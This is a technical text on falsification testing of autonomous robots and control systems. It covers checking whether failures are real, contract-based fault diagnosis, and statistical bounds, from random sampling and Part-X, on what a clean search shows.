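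For the comparison to be fair, the groups without computed obstacles must also be able to create the hard situation. For example, the small grid with three checkpoints has 22 places for a wall, so a search that can place four walls has 7,315 possible layouts, including the one that the flow method finds. The two-door rescue would be a weaker test because a search has only two doors to choose from and might find the right one quickly. The refuelling test is probably better because its eight walls are hard to find by trial and error.

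All four groups also need the same definition of success. Counting every crash would favour the unstructured groups, which can produce many early falls and impossible layouts. The researchers should count only fair failures in which the robot had already reached the decision the tester wanted to see, and report the lowest robustness among those failures.

The time needed to compute the cuts should count against the budget, although it will rarely matter. The whole computation for the Mars mission took about 122 seconds, roughly as long as three simulations in the pedestrian scenario, which took about 40 seconds each.

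Repeating the experiment takes much more computing time. Elimelech and colleagues made 20 attempts with each method in their comparison, which is about the minimum. Suppose the combination finds a fair failure in 18 of 20 attempts and search alone finds one in 12 of 20. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time. Four groups, with 20 attempts each and 1,500 simulations per attempt, require 120,000 simulations. At 40 seconds each, they would take about 56 days on one computer, or a little over a day on 50.

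## Deciding whether a failure is real and fair

The search ends with a setting and a negative robustness score. Before anyone repairs the robot, the tester has to rule out mistakes in the simulator, the requirement, the harness and the ranges. There is no point asking whether the test was fair if the run can't be repeated, so the tester checks repeatability first.

| Check | Bad result | What to repair |
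|---|---|---|
| Replay the run | It passes, or its score changes | The simulator or the log |
| Score the run with a second monitor | The two verdicts disagree | The formula or one of the monitors |
| Compare the blocked moves with the computed cuts | A move is open or blocked at the wrong stage | The harness |
| Run a competent reference system in the same setting | It fails too | Probably the ranges |
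| Change the setting and the time step slightly | The failure disappears | The simulator, if a finer time step removes it |

If a failure survives all five, the system needs the repair.

### Replaying the run

A replay needs the setting, the random seed and the full starting state. If the simulator is supposed to be deterministic but the replay passes, something is missing from the log, or the result depends on how the computer schedules its work.

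When sensor noise is random, a robot can pass one replay and still have a real fault. If it fails three of 20 reruns of the same setting with new seeds, the fault is intermittent, and its true rate is probably between 3 and 38 per cent. The reruns will also tend to score better than the original run, because the search picked that run for its low score, which was partly due to bad luck.

Rounding can also invalidate a replay. One ARCH-COMP benchmark requires a throttle angle strictly below 61.2 degrees. The tool ARIsTEO found failures at angles just under the limit, but the results file rounded the angle to exactly 61.2, so the organisers' checking program rejected the inputs as invalid. According to Khandait and colleagues, the file format limited precision to keep file sizes reasonable. Searches often end at the edge of a range, so the tester should save settings at full precision.

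### Scoring the run with a second monitor

The competition has checked submitted failures since 2021. A separate program tests whether the inputs are within their permitted ranges, whether the run violates the requirement, and whether the reported robustness matches the verdict. The organisers found no sign of cheating and introduced the checks to catch technical and human errors.

The 2025 results show that these checks are necessary, and that the checker can also be wrong. For a neural-network controller that positions a levitating magnet, the checker rejected several failures from ARIsTEO and ATheNA that manual inspection confirmed were real. The checker's developer had not taken part that year, and the organisers didn't have time to find the bug. For two requirements on a fuel controller, the search algorithm Part-X reported a violation in all ten attempts, but the checker confirmed none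 of them, and the report doesn't explain why.

If the two monitors disagree, something is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which program is at fault. The tester can usually find out by checking the recorded signals at the moment that determined the score. The second monitor should be written from the plain-language requirement, because two monitors that use the same formula will agree even if its deadline is in the wrong units.

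### False failures from discrete time

A monitor that samples a run at intervals can miss the moment when the robot meets its requirement. Suppose a robot must pass within 0.3 m of a checkpoint. It walks straight over the checkpoint at 1.5 m/s, and the monitor samples its position every half second. One sample falls 0.35 m before the checkpoint and the next 0.40 m after it. The monitor computes a robustness of 0.3 − 0.35 = −0.05 and reports a failure, although the true robustness is +0.3.

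The error has a limit. Every instant is within half a sampling interval of some sample, so a robot with top speed *v* and sampling interval Δ can come closer between samples by at most

*v*Δ/2.

Here the sampling error can be as large as 0.375 m, so a score of −0.05 doesn't establish a violation. With the 0.01-second step that the competition's models use, the limit is 7.5 mm, and a larger violation of this requirement can't be a sampling error.

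For a plain "always" requirement, by contrast, sparse sampling can miss a collision but can't create a false one. When a formula nests one operator inside another, both errors are possible.

FalCAuN, the tool that learns a finite-state machine, had this problem in the competition. It can account for the highest and lowest values between its observation points, which prevents the error unless a requirement nests temporal operators. One nested requirement is that the gap between the last two cars regularly stay at 8 or more for five seconds. FalCAuN's observation points on that benchmark were also five seconds apart, and the checking program didn't confirm the failures FalCAuN reported. Khandait and colleagues had expected some discrepancies from the tool's treatment of time.

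The simulator's time step can also cause a false failure. If a door is open at one step and shut at the next, the robot's leg may end up inside it, and the simulator may then throw the robot across the room. Rerunning the test with half the time step usually exposes this kind of false failure.

### Checking the harness and the setting

For the third check, the tester replays the log through the table of cuts and compares the moves that should have been blocked with those that were. A door that swings into the corridor might obstruct a move that the table leaves open. Or the harness might track the robot's centre while the monitor tracks its front foot, so the two register different stages of the test and the door shuts too early. If a block was missing, the robot's fault may still be genuine, but it belongs in the ordinary bug list because the intended test didn't take place.

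The fourth check exposed the unfair corner in the door example. The reference system must not use hindsight. If the tester searches for a sequence of actions that avoids the closing door, the search may find one in which the robot slows down before the door has moved. No robot would have the information to do that at the time, so the reference should get only the information that the system under test had at each moment.

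In the last check, the tester changes the failing case by about the precision of the real equipment, such as moving the door a centimetre. If the failure disappears, it may be a numerical accident, but it could also be a real failure that occurs only in a narrow range of inputs. In the benchmark where a car must stay below 120, Part-X estimated that at most about 0.07 per cent of inputs break the limit. It still found a violation in all ten attempts, and the checking program confirmed every one. A narrow failure that still occurs with a finer time step should stay on the list.

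### When the system is to blame

Graebener concludes that when a system misses its objective in a computed test, the system is at fault, not the test environment. That follows only if the fairness assumptions held throughout the run.

On the grid, the computation mostly guarantees them. A search over timing, positions and friction, as Graebener and colleagues suggested, can break premises that held there:

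| Premise | How a search can break it |
|---|---|
| The robot sees a block before it commits | The door shuts within the robot's stopping distance |
| A route to the goal remains | A shifted wall leaves a gap narrower than the robot |
| A test agent moves out of the way | The search makes the agent too slow |
| The robot can carry out every move in the model | The floor is too slippery for any legged robot to turn |
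| The robot has enough time | The deadline assumes a dry floor |

The fourth premise is the most awkward. *Flow-Based Reactive Test Synthesis* requires the system to carry out the modelled moves, so a robot that slides into the next cell is at fault, however slippery the floor is. This is reasonable when the floor is fixed, but not when the tester can choose its friction. The tester should therefore agree on a friction range with the designers beforehand and allow the robot to assume that friction will stay within it.

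Blame also depends on what the designers knew. In one trial with two A1 robots, the system's software replanned each time the test agent blocked it. But a robot that stops and calls for help may be doing what its designers intended if nobody told them that a route would always remain open.

### Tracing the failure to a component

If the system is at fault, the engineers still need to find the part that failed. Graebener's thesis proposes a method based on *assume-guarantee contracts*, which Graebener, Incer and Murray (2025), in *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems*, developed further. A contract lists what a component may assume about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. In any run, the contract is in one of three states:

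- **ACTIVE**: the assumptions and the guarantees hold.
- **FAIL**: the assumptions hold, but a guarantee doesn't.
- **IDLE**: an assumption doesn't hold, so the component can't be blamed.

The robot in the door example took 0.2 seconds to react, while the reference robot took 0.1. With some invented contracts, the diagnosis at a friction of 0.4 might look like this:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees | Recorded value | State |
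|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | The door is lit | Reports a shut door within 0.05 s | 0.15 s | FAIL |
| Planner | It receives the report | Orders a stop within 0.05 s | 0.05 s | ACTIVE |
| Legs | Speed at most 1.5 m/s, friction at least 0.4 | Stop within 0.29 m of the order | 0.287 m | ACTIVE |

The camera is the faulty part. If the friction had been 0.3 and the camera had worked, the legs' contract would have been IDLE and no component would have been at fault. The tester would then have to decide whether the floor was outside the agreed range or the legs' contract was too narrow for the robot's job.

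A real robot has too many contracts to check by eye. The method uses Pacti, an open-source Python package that combines component contracts into a contract for the whole system. *Pacti* (2023) notes that earlier tools didn't require a contract to use only the variables at a component's interface, which limited how well they scaled. Pacti eliminates the internal variables, and the diagnosis takes advantage of the way it does so:

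1. Combine the contracts one component at a time, and record which component statements Pacti used to derive each system-level guarantee.
2. After a failure, look up the violated guarantee and check the recorded statements against the log.
3. If a component broke a guarantee while all its assumptions held, mark it as faulty.
4. If one of its assumptions failed, find the statements about other components that should have ensured it, and check those in the same way.

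One of Graebener's examples has three components. The first guarantees *a* ≤ 2 and the second guarantees *b* ≤ 3, each provided its own input is between 0 and 2. The third assumes that *a* and *b* are at most 5, and guarantees an output *o* no larger than either. Together they guarantee *o* ≤ 2. In the failed run, the first two components each receive an input of 1, and *a* = 2, *b* = 7 and *o* = 3.

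The record for *o* ≤ 2 contains *a* ≤ 2, which holds, and *o* ≤ *a*, which doesn't. This makes the third component suspect, but its assumption *b* ≤ 5 failed. Pacti traces that assumption to the second component's guarantee *b* ≤ 3, which also failed. The second component's input was in range, so that component is faulty.

Graebener reports that this took six checks instead of ten, but the six counts the two limits on the second component's input as one check, while the ten counts them separately. Counting them separately in both gives seven checks instead of ten. In a larger example with four components, the method checked six of 21 statements. Both examples are small, made-up systems, and in the worst case the method has to check every statement. It may be more useful for keeping engineers from chasing errors in the log that are unrelated to the failure than for reducing the number of checks.

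### What a contract can miss

Graebener also applied the method to simplified versions of problems that Caltech's van Alice had in 2007. In one, Alice braked at a junction where other cars were waiting. Braking tilted its laser sensors towards the ground, so it briefly lost sight of them. When the cars reappeared, Alice treated them as new arrivals and drove into the junction ahead of them. The method attributes the failure to the perception component, which failed to meet its guarantee that the perceived state of the junction would match the real one.

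This is correct according to the contract, but it doesn't determine what the engineers should change. They could stabilise the sensors, or have the planner remember a car for a few seconds after it disappears. They might decide that no perception system can meet such a strict guarantee during hard braking, and rewrite the contract. Graebener and colleagues acknowledge that a FAIL can mean either a faulty component or a contract that doesn't correctly describe the conditions in which the component works.

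In the other example, Alice stopped halfway through a left turn because its emergency system measured the distance straight ahead, to a concrete barrier, instead of along the curved path. The diagnosis covered three of seven components and attributed the failure to the emergency stop.

Mitra and colleagues instead traced Alice's elimination to the loop between its steering limit, braking rule and planner, and contract tracing is much less suited to such a failure. The proof that it finds the faulty component applies only when the violated guarantee follows from the component contracts. If every component satisfies its contract and the system still fails, the guarantee didn't follow from those contracts. Combining accurate contracts might have exposed this gap before the race. However, the version in the thesis can't combine two components in a feedback loop if each makes assumptions about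 what it receives from the other, as in the loop that stopped Alice.

The method has other limits. It is guaranteed to find the faulty component only if the log is complete. It can't detect two faults that cancel each other out, and if one component's fault violates another's assumptions, it can't tell whether the second component is faulty too. The thesis version handles only linear inequalities, although the 2025 paper includes an example in propositional logic. A clean result in one run is also weak evidence that a component is correct in general. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) leaves open whether there is a sound way to extend testing from ordinary requirements to contracts.

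### Ranking failures by likelihood and severity

A search for the lowest robustness tends to combine extreme values, so the worst case found may be very unlikely in practice. If the tester has a long list of genuine failures, it makes sense to ask which will happen most often.

*Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most likely failure instead of the most severe one. In the notation of the survey by Corso and colleagues, it looks for the disturbances *x* that

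maximize *p*(*x*), subject to *f*(*x*) ∉ ψ,

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of those disturbances. The search chooses a disturbance at each step of the run, often by reinforcement learning or tree search. Each choice carries a penalty that grows as the disturbance becomes less likely. A run that ends without a failure receives a further large penalty, which is smaller if the system came close to failing. The best total therefore belongs to the most probable failure.

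For example, suppose a distance sensor has independent, normally distributed errors, and a robot crashes if the errors over four readings add up to four standard deviations. A single error of four standard deviations would cause a crash, and so would four errors of one standard deviation each. Each error lowers the log-probability by half its square, so the single large error lowers it by 4²/2 = 8 and the four small ones lower it by 4 × 1/2 = 2. The four small errors are therefore *e*⁶, or about 400, times as likely, so the engineers should look at steady small errors first.

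A constrained test complicates this because the tester chose to shut the door. The ranking can use the probability of a slippery floor or a slow camera, but the result is the likelihood of failure given that a door shuts in front of the robot. It doesn't account for how often that happens in the robot's workplace.

The estimated probability of a failure can be badly wrong if it treats related errors as independent. Suppose a camera misses an obstacle in 1 per cent of frames, and a crash requires 20 misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability of 20 in a row is 10⁻⁴⁰, and the tester would rank the failure last. But if low sunlight causes the misses, all 20 may happen together on any clear evening. Before dismissing a failure as unlikely, the tester should look for a single cause that could produce the whole sequence.

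A low failure probability may not be reassuring, even if the estimate is correct. A failure that occurs once in a million trips will happen about once a day in a fleet of 5,000 robots that each make 200 trips a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on the harm. Engineers can reasonably fix more common problems first if the robot bumps into a door, but not if it knocks someone down a staircase.

Likelihood is therefore useful for ranking failures of similar severity, but low likelihood is a poor reason to drop a severe one. The tester should record the physical consequence of each failure, such as the impact speed and what the robot hit, alongside its score and estimated probability.

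## What it means when the search finds no failure

Suppose the search uses its whole simulation budget and every fair run passes. The tester might then want to report one of three things:

- The search found no failure.
- Failures are rare among settings drawn from a stated distribution.
- No setting in the range causes a failure.

The search log is enough to report that the search found no failure. That report is easy to confuse with two other claims that need different evidence. A claim that failures are rare needs random runs, and a claim that none exist needs a proof or an assumption about the settings nobody tested. All three apply only to the simulator and the ranges of settings the tester chose.

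### What a clean search leaves open

Two robots can behave identically in all 1,500 settings that a search tries, even though one of them falls when the friction coefficient is between 0.4136 and 0.4138, a range the search never tested. Their logs are the same, so the tester can't tell from them which robot is in the simulator. To rule out such a failure, the tester needs information beyond the log, such as a limit on how quickly robustness can change as the settings change.

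In *Part-X*, Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) call it an important open question what we can conclude when falsification finds no failure. Falsification is faster than random sampling because it concentrates on settings that seem likely to produce failures, but this leaves large parts of the range untested. They argue that the lack of a guarantee when no failure is found keeps falsification out of certification. Corso and colleagues note that proving a black-box system has no failures may take a prohibitively large, or even infinite, number of runs. The method in *Barrier-Based Test Synthesis for Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Timed Reach-Avoid Specifications* chooses the hardest test at each moment, but passing those tests doesn't prove that the system has no failures either.

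### What independent random runs can exclude

Suppose the tester draws every setting independently from the same distribution, and a fraction *p* of such settings fail. A single run passes with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* runs all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If this number is small, a clean sample would be very surprising. After *n* clean runs, the tester can therefore exclude a failure probability of *p* or more at confidence

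1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the failure probability *p* is 0.01, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* = 299 runs is 0.99²⁹⁹, or 4.95 per cent. So 299 runs without a failure exclude a failure probability of 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. With 298 runs, the confidence is just below 95 per cent.

| Failure probability to exclude | Clean runs for 95% confidence | Clean runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
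| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

If *n* independent random runs produce no failure, the probability of failure per run is below roughly 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that it is below one in a million therefore takes about three million runs without a failure. At 40 seconds each, they would take nearly four years on one computer.

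The number of clean runs needed also depends on the formula. Corso and colleagues give a more general bound, Hoeffding's inequality, which would require 18,445 clean runs to exclude a failure rate of 1 per cent at the same confidence. This bound is valid, but it requires far more runs than necessary when there are no failures.

The 95 per cent describes the procedure. If at least 1 per cent of settings fail, a sample of 299 will contain no failures no more than 5 per cent of the time. This does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the failure probability is below 1 per cent. That chance depends on what the tester believed beforehand, and Corso and colleagues describe a Bayesian method for calculating it. If the tester starts out considering every failure probability equally plausible, 299 runs without a failure leave a 4.9 per cent chance that the true value is above 1 per cent. A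 tester who initially considered high failure probabilities more plausible than low ones would need more runs to reach the same result.

The formula also shows that a few runs establish little. *Formal Verification of Safety Critical Autonomous Systems via Bayesian Optimization* (2020) predicted a region that should contain a Segway's path with at least 95 per cent probability, and seven real runs all stayed inside it. Those runs alone rule out only escape probabilities above about 35 per cent. The paper's 95 per cent figure came from a separate sample of how far the Segway's path deviated from the simulated one.

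In a constrained test, only admissible runs count. If 1,000 simulations yield only 20 admissible runs and all 20 pass, the tester can rule out only a failure probability above 14 per cent.

The tester should also fix the number of runs in advance and count every fair failure. If one run in 299 fails, the tester can exclude only failure probabilities above about 1.6 per cent. Discarding that sample and drawing others until one has no failures would invalidate the result, because a robot that fails in 1 per cent of settings has a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one such sample in 20 attempts. If the engineers repair the robot after a failure, they need a new sample, because they may have fitted the repair to the settings in the old one.

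### Why the optimizer's runs don't count

Clean runs from an optimizer are sometimes stronger evidence than clean random runs, because the optimizer looks for failures. The formula can't be used to calculate how much stronger, because it requires independent settings from one fixed distribution, and an optimizer chooses each setting in response to earlier scores. If the optimizer gets stuck near one setting, a thousand of its runs may be almost the same test.

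ForeSee's results in the 2026 competition show how large the error can be. In ten attempts, it failed to break the requirement that the gap between the last two cars regularly reach 15. If each attempt used its full budget, that makes 15,000 runs without a failure, and the formula would rule out any failure probability above 0.02 per cent. But random sampling broke the same requirement after about 12 runs on average, which suggests that around 8 per cent of random inputs fail, about 400 times the formula's limit.

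*Importance sampling* is a valid way to concentrate on dangerous settings. The tester draws settings from a distribution *q* that makes failures more common than under the distribution of interest, *p*, and weights each failure in a setting *x* by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). Suppose icy floors make up 1 per cent of the distribution of interest, but the tester uses them in half of 1,000 runs. Each failure on ice has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If 25 runs fail, all on ice, the estimated failure probability is 25 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.05 per cent.

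The weighted estimate requires a known *q* that gives every possible failure some chance of appearing, which an ordinary optimizer doesn't supply. When no run fails, the estimate is also zero however many runs there are, so the tester still needs a separate bound on the probability of failure.

*A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling* (2021) presents another method that can favour safety-critical cases and, under a certain condition, still converge to an unbiased result. Convergence describes what happens as the number of runs grows, so it doesn't by itself justify stating a percentage after 1,500 runs.

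### Drawing a fresh sample after the search

The simplest remedy is to reserve some runs for random tests that the search can't influence. Statisticians call this the *holdout method*. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a related problem, estimating which states a system can reach. The researchers fitted a region around the end points of some simulations, then ran new simulations and counted how many ended outside it.

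In a test with 3,000 simulations of an oscillator, using half for fitting and half for checking gave an upper limit of 1.8 per cent on the probability of ending outside the region, with 99.9999999 per cent confidence. An existing method that used all 3,000 for fitting gave a limit of 3.5 per cent. It also took about 22 minutes instead of 10 to 15 seconds, because it had to repeat the fit with individual simulations left out. For a quadrotor model, the limit was 1.9 per cent with the best split and 5.1 per cent with the existing method.

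The limit depends on how the simulations are split. When Dietrich and colleagues kept back only ten of the 3,000, the limit rose to 87 per cent, even though the region was about as good.

In a constrained test limited to 1,500 simulations, the tester might use 1,200 for the search and 300 random runs for the check. The system, ranges, distribution and requirement must be final before the check begins. If a random run fails, the search missed a failure, and the tester can start a new search from that setting.

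Random runs from before the search can also count, but only if the tester didn't use them to adjust the ranges or the fairness conditions. Testers often do use them that way, so a random sample taken at the end is easier to defend.

### A bound on the lowest score

Random runs can also give a lower bound on the robustness of most settings. Let *r* be the lowest score in *N* independent runs, and consider the lowest-scoring 1 per cent of all settings. If *r* is higher than every score in that group, then every run missed the group, which has probability 0.99ᴺ. With 299 runs, this probability is just under 5 per cent, so the tester can be 95 per cent confident that at least 99 per cent of settings score *r* or more.

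Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022), in *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification*, derived this result from *scenario optimization*, which replaces an infinite set of possible cases with a random sample and limits the probability that a new case breaks the solution. For confidence γ that at most a fraction ε of runs score below *r*, the number of runs must satisfy

*N* ≥ ln(1 − γ)/ln(1 − ε).

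The number of parameters doesn't appear in this formula. A random sample estimates the share of settings that score badly without locating them, so a test with 50 parameters needs no more runs than a test with two.

Akella and colleagues tried the method on simulated robots that had 30 seconds to reach their goals while staying at least 15 centimetres apart. They set ε at 2.75 per cent and the confidence at 99.9999 per cent, which requires 496 runs. In a sample of 500 runs with three robots, the lowest score was 0.0103, so every run passed. They then simulated 20,000 more runs, and 0.13 per cent scored below 0.0103, well under the 2.75 per cent limit. The limit also held when they repeated the procedure 50 times, and another 50 times with six robots and the same number of runs.

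However, in at least one repetition with three robots, the lowest score was −2.26, a clear failure, although the first sample had shown no failures. The bound from that sample was still correct, because it allowed up to 2.75 per cent of runs to score lower, by any amount. The method describes a kind of worst case, but it does not bound the worst possible score.

The tester can use the same reasoning to check a search. Suppose the worst case found has a robustness of 0.06 m, and none of 299 fresh random runs scores lower. The tester can then say, with 95 per cent confidence, that less than 1 per cent of settings would score below 0.06 m.

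### Covering the whole range

A tester can show that no failure exists by combining a grid of runs with a *Lipschitz bound*, a known limit on how fast robustness changes between settings. If robustness changes by at most *L* per unit of distance and one setting has robustness *m*, no setting closer to it than *m*/*L* can fail. The tester needs to run enough settings for these regions to cover the whole range.

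The repaired robot in the door example shows how much the assumption contributes. Its robustness falls by at most 1 metre for each metre that the door distance shrinks, and by at most 0.717 metres per unit of friction. At the centre of the range, with the door shutting 1.0 m away and a friction of 0.6, it scores 0.659 m. The edges are 0.5 m and 0.2 units of friction away, so no setting can score lower than

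0.659 − 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.717 = 0.016 m.

A single run therefore proves that the robot never hits the door within the range, but only because the formula gives almost exact limits. If the tester knew only that the limits were no more than twice as high, an even grid would need 11 × 11 = 121 runs to prove the same thing.

The count grows quickly with the number of parameters. If each new parameter also needs 11 values, the comparison with random sampling looks like this:

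| Parameters | Grid runs to exclude every failure | Random runs to exclude a 1% failure probability at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 121 | 299 |
| 3 | 1,331 | 299 |
| 5 | 161,051 | 299 |
| 10 | about 26 billion | 299 |

Dietrich and colleagues argue that, in their setting, any method that turns a probabilistic guarantee into a certain one needs extra assumptions about how the system moves, and the number of simulations it needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) derives formal connections between the holdout method, scenario optimization and conformal prediction, all of which give only probabilistic guarantees.

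A reactive test often breaks the assumption that the score's rate of change has a finite limit, because the score can jump between branches. The tester would then have to cover each branch separately and know exactly where the boundaries lie. Estimating the limit from the runs is also risky, because the steepest change may lie between two tested settings.

Some tools instead report how evenly the runs fill the range. Corso and colleagues describe two such measures. *Dispersion* is the radius of the largest ball in the range that contains no tested setting. *Star discrepancy* is the largest difference between a region's share of the runs and its share of the volume. For example, if a quarter of the range received only a tenth of the runs, the difference for that region is 15 percentage points. These measures can show that an optimizer concentrated its runs in one corner of the range, but they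 can't rule out a failure between two tested settings because they don't account for how the score behaves there.

### Part-X and its assumptions

Part-X tries to get more from each run than random sampling does, without requiring a known limit on the rate of change. The algorithm divides the range into boxes and works as follows:

1. Run some simulations in each undecided box and fit a Gaussian process to the scores.
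2. Use the fitted model to estimate the lowest and highest plausible scores in the box.
3. Label the box as passing if even the lowest plausible score is above zero, and as failing if even the highest is below zero.
4. Cut each undecided box in two along a randomly chosen parameter, and return to step 1.
5. Keep spending some runs on the labelled boxes, and reopen any box whose label no longer fits the results.

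The search stops when the budget runs out, or when every box is either labeled or too small to split. The output includes an estimate, with confidence bounds, of the share of the range where the system fails.

The theory assumes that the score is bounded and is smooth within each of a collection of regions, and that the initial runs produce a model that passes a cross-validation check. It also treats the Gaussian process's settings, such as how quickly the score varies along each parameter, as known, whereas the algorithm estimates them from the runs. If a narrow dip in the score falls between the runs, the fitted model may be too smooth and the algorithm may mislabel the box. The 2021 version covers only deterministic systems.

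Pedrielli and colleagues tested Part-X on a simulated F-16 with an automatic ground-avoidance system. The search varied the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw, and the test required its altitude to stay above zero for 15 seconds. At each starting altitude, they ran Part-X 50 times with 5,000 simulations per run, and used the same total of 250,000 simulations for uniform random sampling.

| Starting altitude (ft) | Part-X attempts that found a failure | Random attempts that found a failure | Lowest score, Part-X (ft) | Lowest score, random (ft) |
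|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,338.0 | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 | −0.45 | −0.33 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 | −0.04 | 0.07 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 2,350.0 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 11.62 | 11.68 |
| 2,400.0 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 61.68 | 61.73 |

At 2,338.4 feet, all 250,000 random runs passed. This rules out a failure probability above about 0.0012 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, but Part-X still found failures. The two results are consistent. Part-X estimated that about 0.0003 per cent of the range fails, and if that estimate is right, 250,000 random runs would miss every failure about 43 per cent of the time. A single Part-X search would probably have misled the tester too, since 46 of the 50 searches found no failures.

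At 2,338.5 feet, neither method found a failure, but Part-X still gave an upper bound of about 0.0009 per cent. Pedrielli and colleagues treat a result like this as inconclusive and leave the engineer to decide whether to tolerate the remaining probability or continue sampling.

The table also shows that the lowest score rises by almost exactly one foot for each extra foot of starting altitude. This makes it very plausible that the failures disappear just below 2,338.5 feet and that the aircraft has a wide margin at 2,400 feet. This regular pattern is more reassuring than the number of clean runs, but it too relies on an assumption, which is that the pattern holds between the tested altitudes.

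### Probabilistic guarantees in the 2025 competition

The organisers of ARCH-COMP want tools to report probabilistic guarantees, because these matter most when nobody finds a failure. In 2025, Khandait and colleagues received such results only for Part-X, with a budget of 2,000 simulations. They published lower and upper 95 per cent bounds on the share of inputs that fail, but chose not to analyse them in depth.

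A closer look at the numbers is discouraging. In nine cases both bounds are exactly zero, which would mean that no measurable share of inputs fails. In all nine, either Part-X itself or another tool reported a failure. These are some of them:

| Requirement | Input format | Printed bounds | Failures reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every gap in the line of cars stays above 7.5 | Fixed | 0 to 0 | Part-X, in 10 of 10 attempts |
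| Transmission stays in second gear for 2.5 s | Fixed | 0 to 0 | Part-X, in 10 of 10 attempts |
| Gap regularly stays at 8 or more for 5 s | Free | 0 to 0 | FReaK, in 10 of 10 attempts |
| Steam condenser holds its pressure | Free | 0 to 0 | FReaK, in 10 of 10 attempts |

A single failing point has no volume, so a zero bound and a counterexample can both be correct. But a method that finds a failure in every attempt is probably not finding only isolated points. The number of parameters more likely explains the disagreement. In the fixed format, the line of cars has 20 throttle values and 20 brake values, and 2,000 runs are very few for a 40-dimensional range, so the fitted models may predict a pass nearly everywhere.

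The bounds can also be too high. For the requirement that the last gap regularly reach 15, Part-X estimated that between 23 and 100 per cent of inputs fail in the fixed format, while random sampling suggests about 8 per cent. These results are very hard to reconcile if both methods drew inputs uniformly from the same range.

Part-X did much better on the F-16 in the 2021 study, which had three parameters and a smooth score. A constrained test with a few search parameters is closer to that case, provided the tester runs it separately in each branch. A fresh random sample is still a sensible check on the bounds.

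### Wording the result

If no failure exists in a range, failures are also rare there under any distribution the tester uses, and no correct search will find one. But failures can still exist when they are rare and a search finds none. The F-16 at 2,338.4 feet had extremely rare failures, and most searches missed them.

A tester who claims that failures are rare also has to specify the distribution of settings. In the door example, the same robot failed in 1.65 or 13 per cent of settings, depending on how the tester set the range. These bounds don't show whether the distribution matches real use.

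| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| An optimizer used its whole budget without finding a failure | "A search of 1,200 simulations found no fair failure in these ranges. The lowest score was 0.06 m." |
| 299 independent random runs all passed | "At 95 per cent confidence, fewer than 1 per cent of settings drawn from this distribution fail in the simulator." |
| The lowest score in 299 independent random runs was 0.08 m | "At 95 per cent confidence, at least 99 per cent of settings drawn from this distribution score 0.08 m or more." |
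| Part-X gave an upper bound of 0.001 per cent | "If the fitted models are accurate, at most 0.001 per cent of this range fails, at 95 per cent confidence." |
| A grid covered the range under a known Lipschitz bound | "No setting in these ranges fails in the simulator, provided the score changes no faster than the stated limit." |
| A proof covered every setting | "No setting in these ranges fails in the model." |

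For a search by an optimizer, the tester should also name the method, the number of restarts and the branches it covered.

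## What the results say about behaviour in operation

Even the strongest of these statements concerns a simulator. The 2022 preprint by Badithela and colleagues went further and suggested that the worst case in a computed test could give confidence about operation. That inference needs five premises:

1. The simulator matches reality closely enough.
2. The search ranges cover the operational domain.
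3. The test objectives cover the behaviours that matter.
4. The search reached the worst case.
5. The deployed system is the one that the tester tested.

If all five premises hold and the worst case is a pass, the system will meet its objective in operation. If one of them fails, the system may still be safe, but the test is no longer a reason to think so. If a tester is 90 per cent sure of each premise, and the doubts are independent, the tester can be only about 59 per cent sure that all five hold.

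Random runs and coverage arguments can support the fourth premise for one layout of obstacles at a time. The other four premises need evidence from outside the search.

### Whether simulated results carry over to hardware

A pass in an imperfect simulator can still hold in operation if the margin is wide enough. If the robustness of a real run never differs from that of the matching simulated run by more than δ, every real run has a robustness of at least the simulated worst case minus δ. The repaired robot in the door example stopped 6.3 cm from the door at worst, so we could conclude that the real robot also passes if the simulator is accurate to 5 cm, but not if it is only accurate to 10 cm.

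The value of δ has to be measured. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) compared the real system's movement with the simulator's prediction from the same state. They used a sample of these comparisons to derive an upper limit on the discrepancy that holds with a stated probability. They then verified the controller in a simulator that could push the system off course by up to that limit.

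The stated probability applies to single steps, not whole runs. If the limit holds for 99 per cent of steps, a run of 300 steps, each a tenth of a second long, will contain three steps outside it on average. To keep 99 per cent of runs entirely within the limit, the tester needs one that is exceeded in at most about one step in 30,000. Establishing such a limit with 95 per cent confidence takes roughly 90,000 independent sample steps, or two and a half hours of walking. Consecutive steps resemble each other, so the real requirement is higher, but still feasible for a laboratory robot.

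A harder problem is that engineers collect most of their hardware data in ordinary conditions, whereas a search moves towards combinations of extreme values, such as a slippery floor and a door that shuts late. The simulator's friction model may be very accurate on dry concrete but poor on wet tiles, and the measured δ would not reveal this.

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) wrote scenarios in Scenic, searched them with VerifAI, then selected some of the simulated cases and repeated them on a test track with a real self-driving car. On the track, 62.5 per cent of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, and 93.3 per cent of those that were safe in simulation were also safe.

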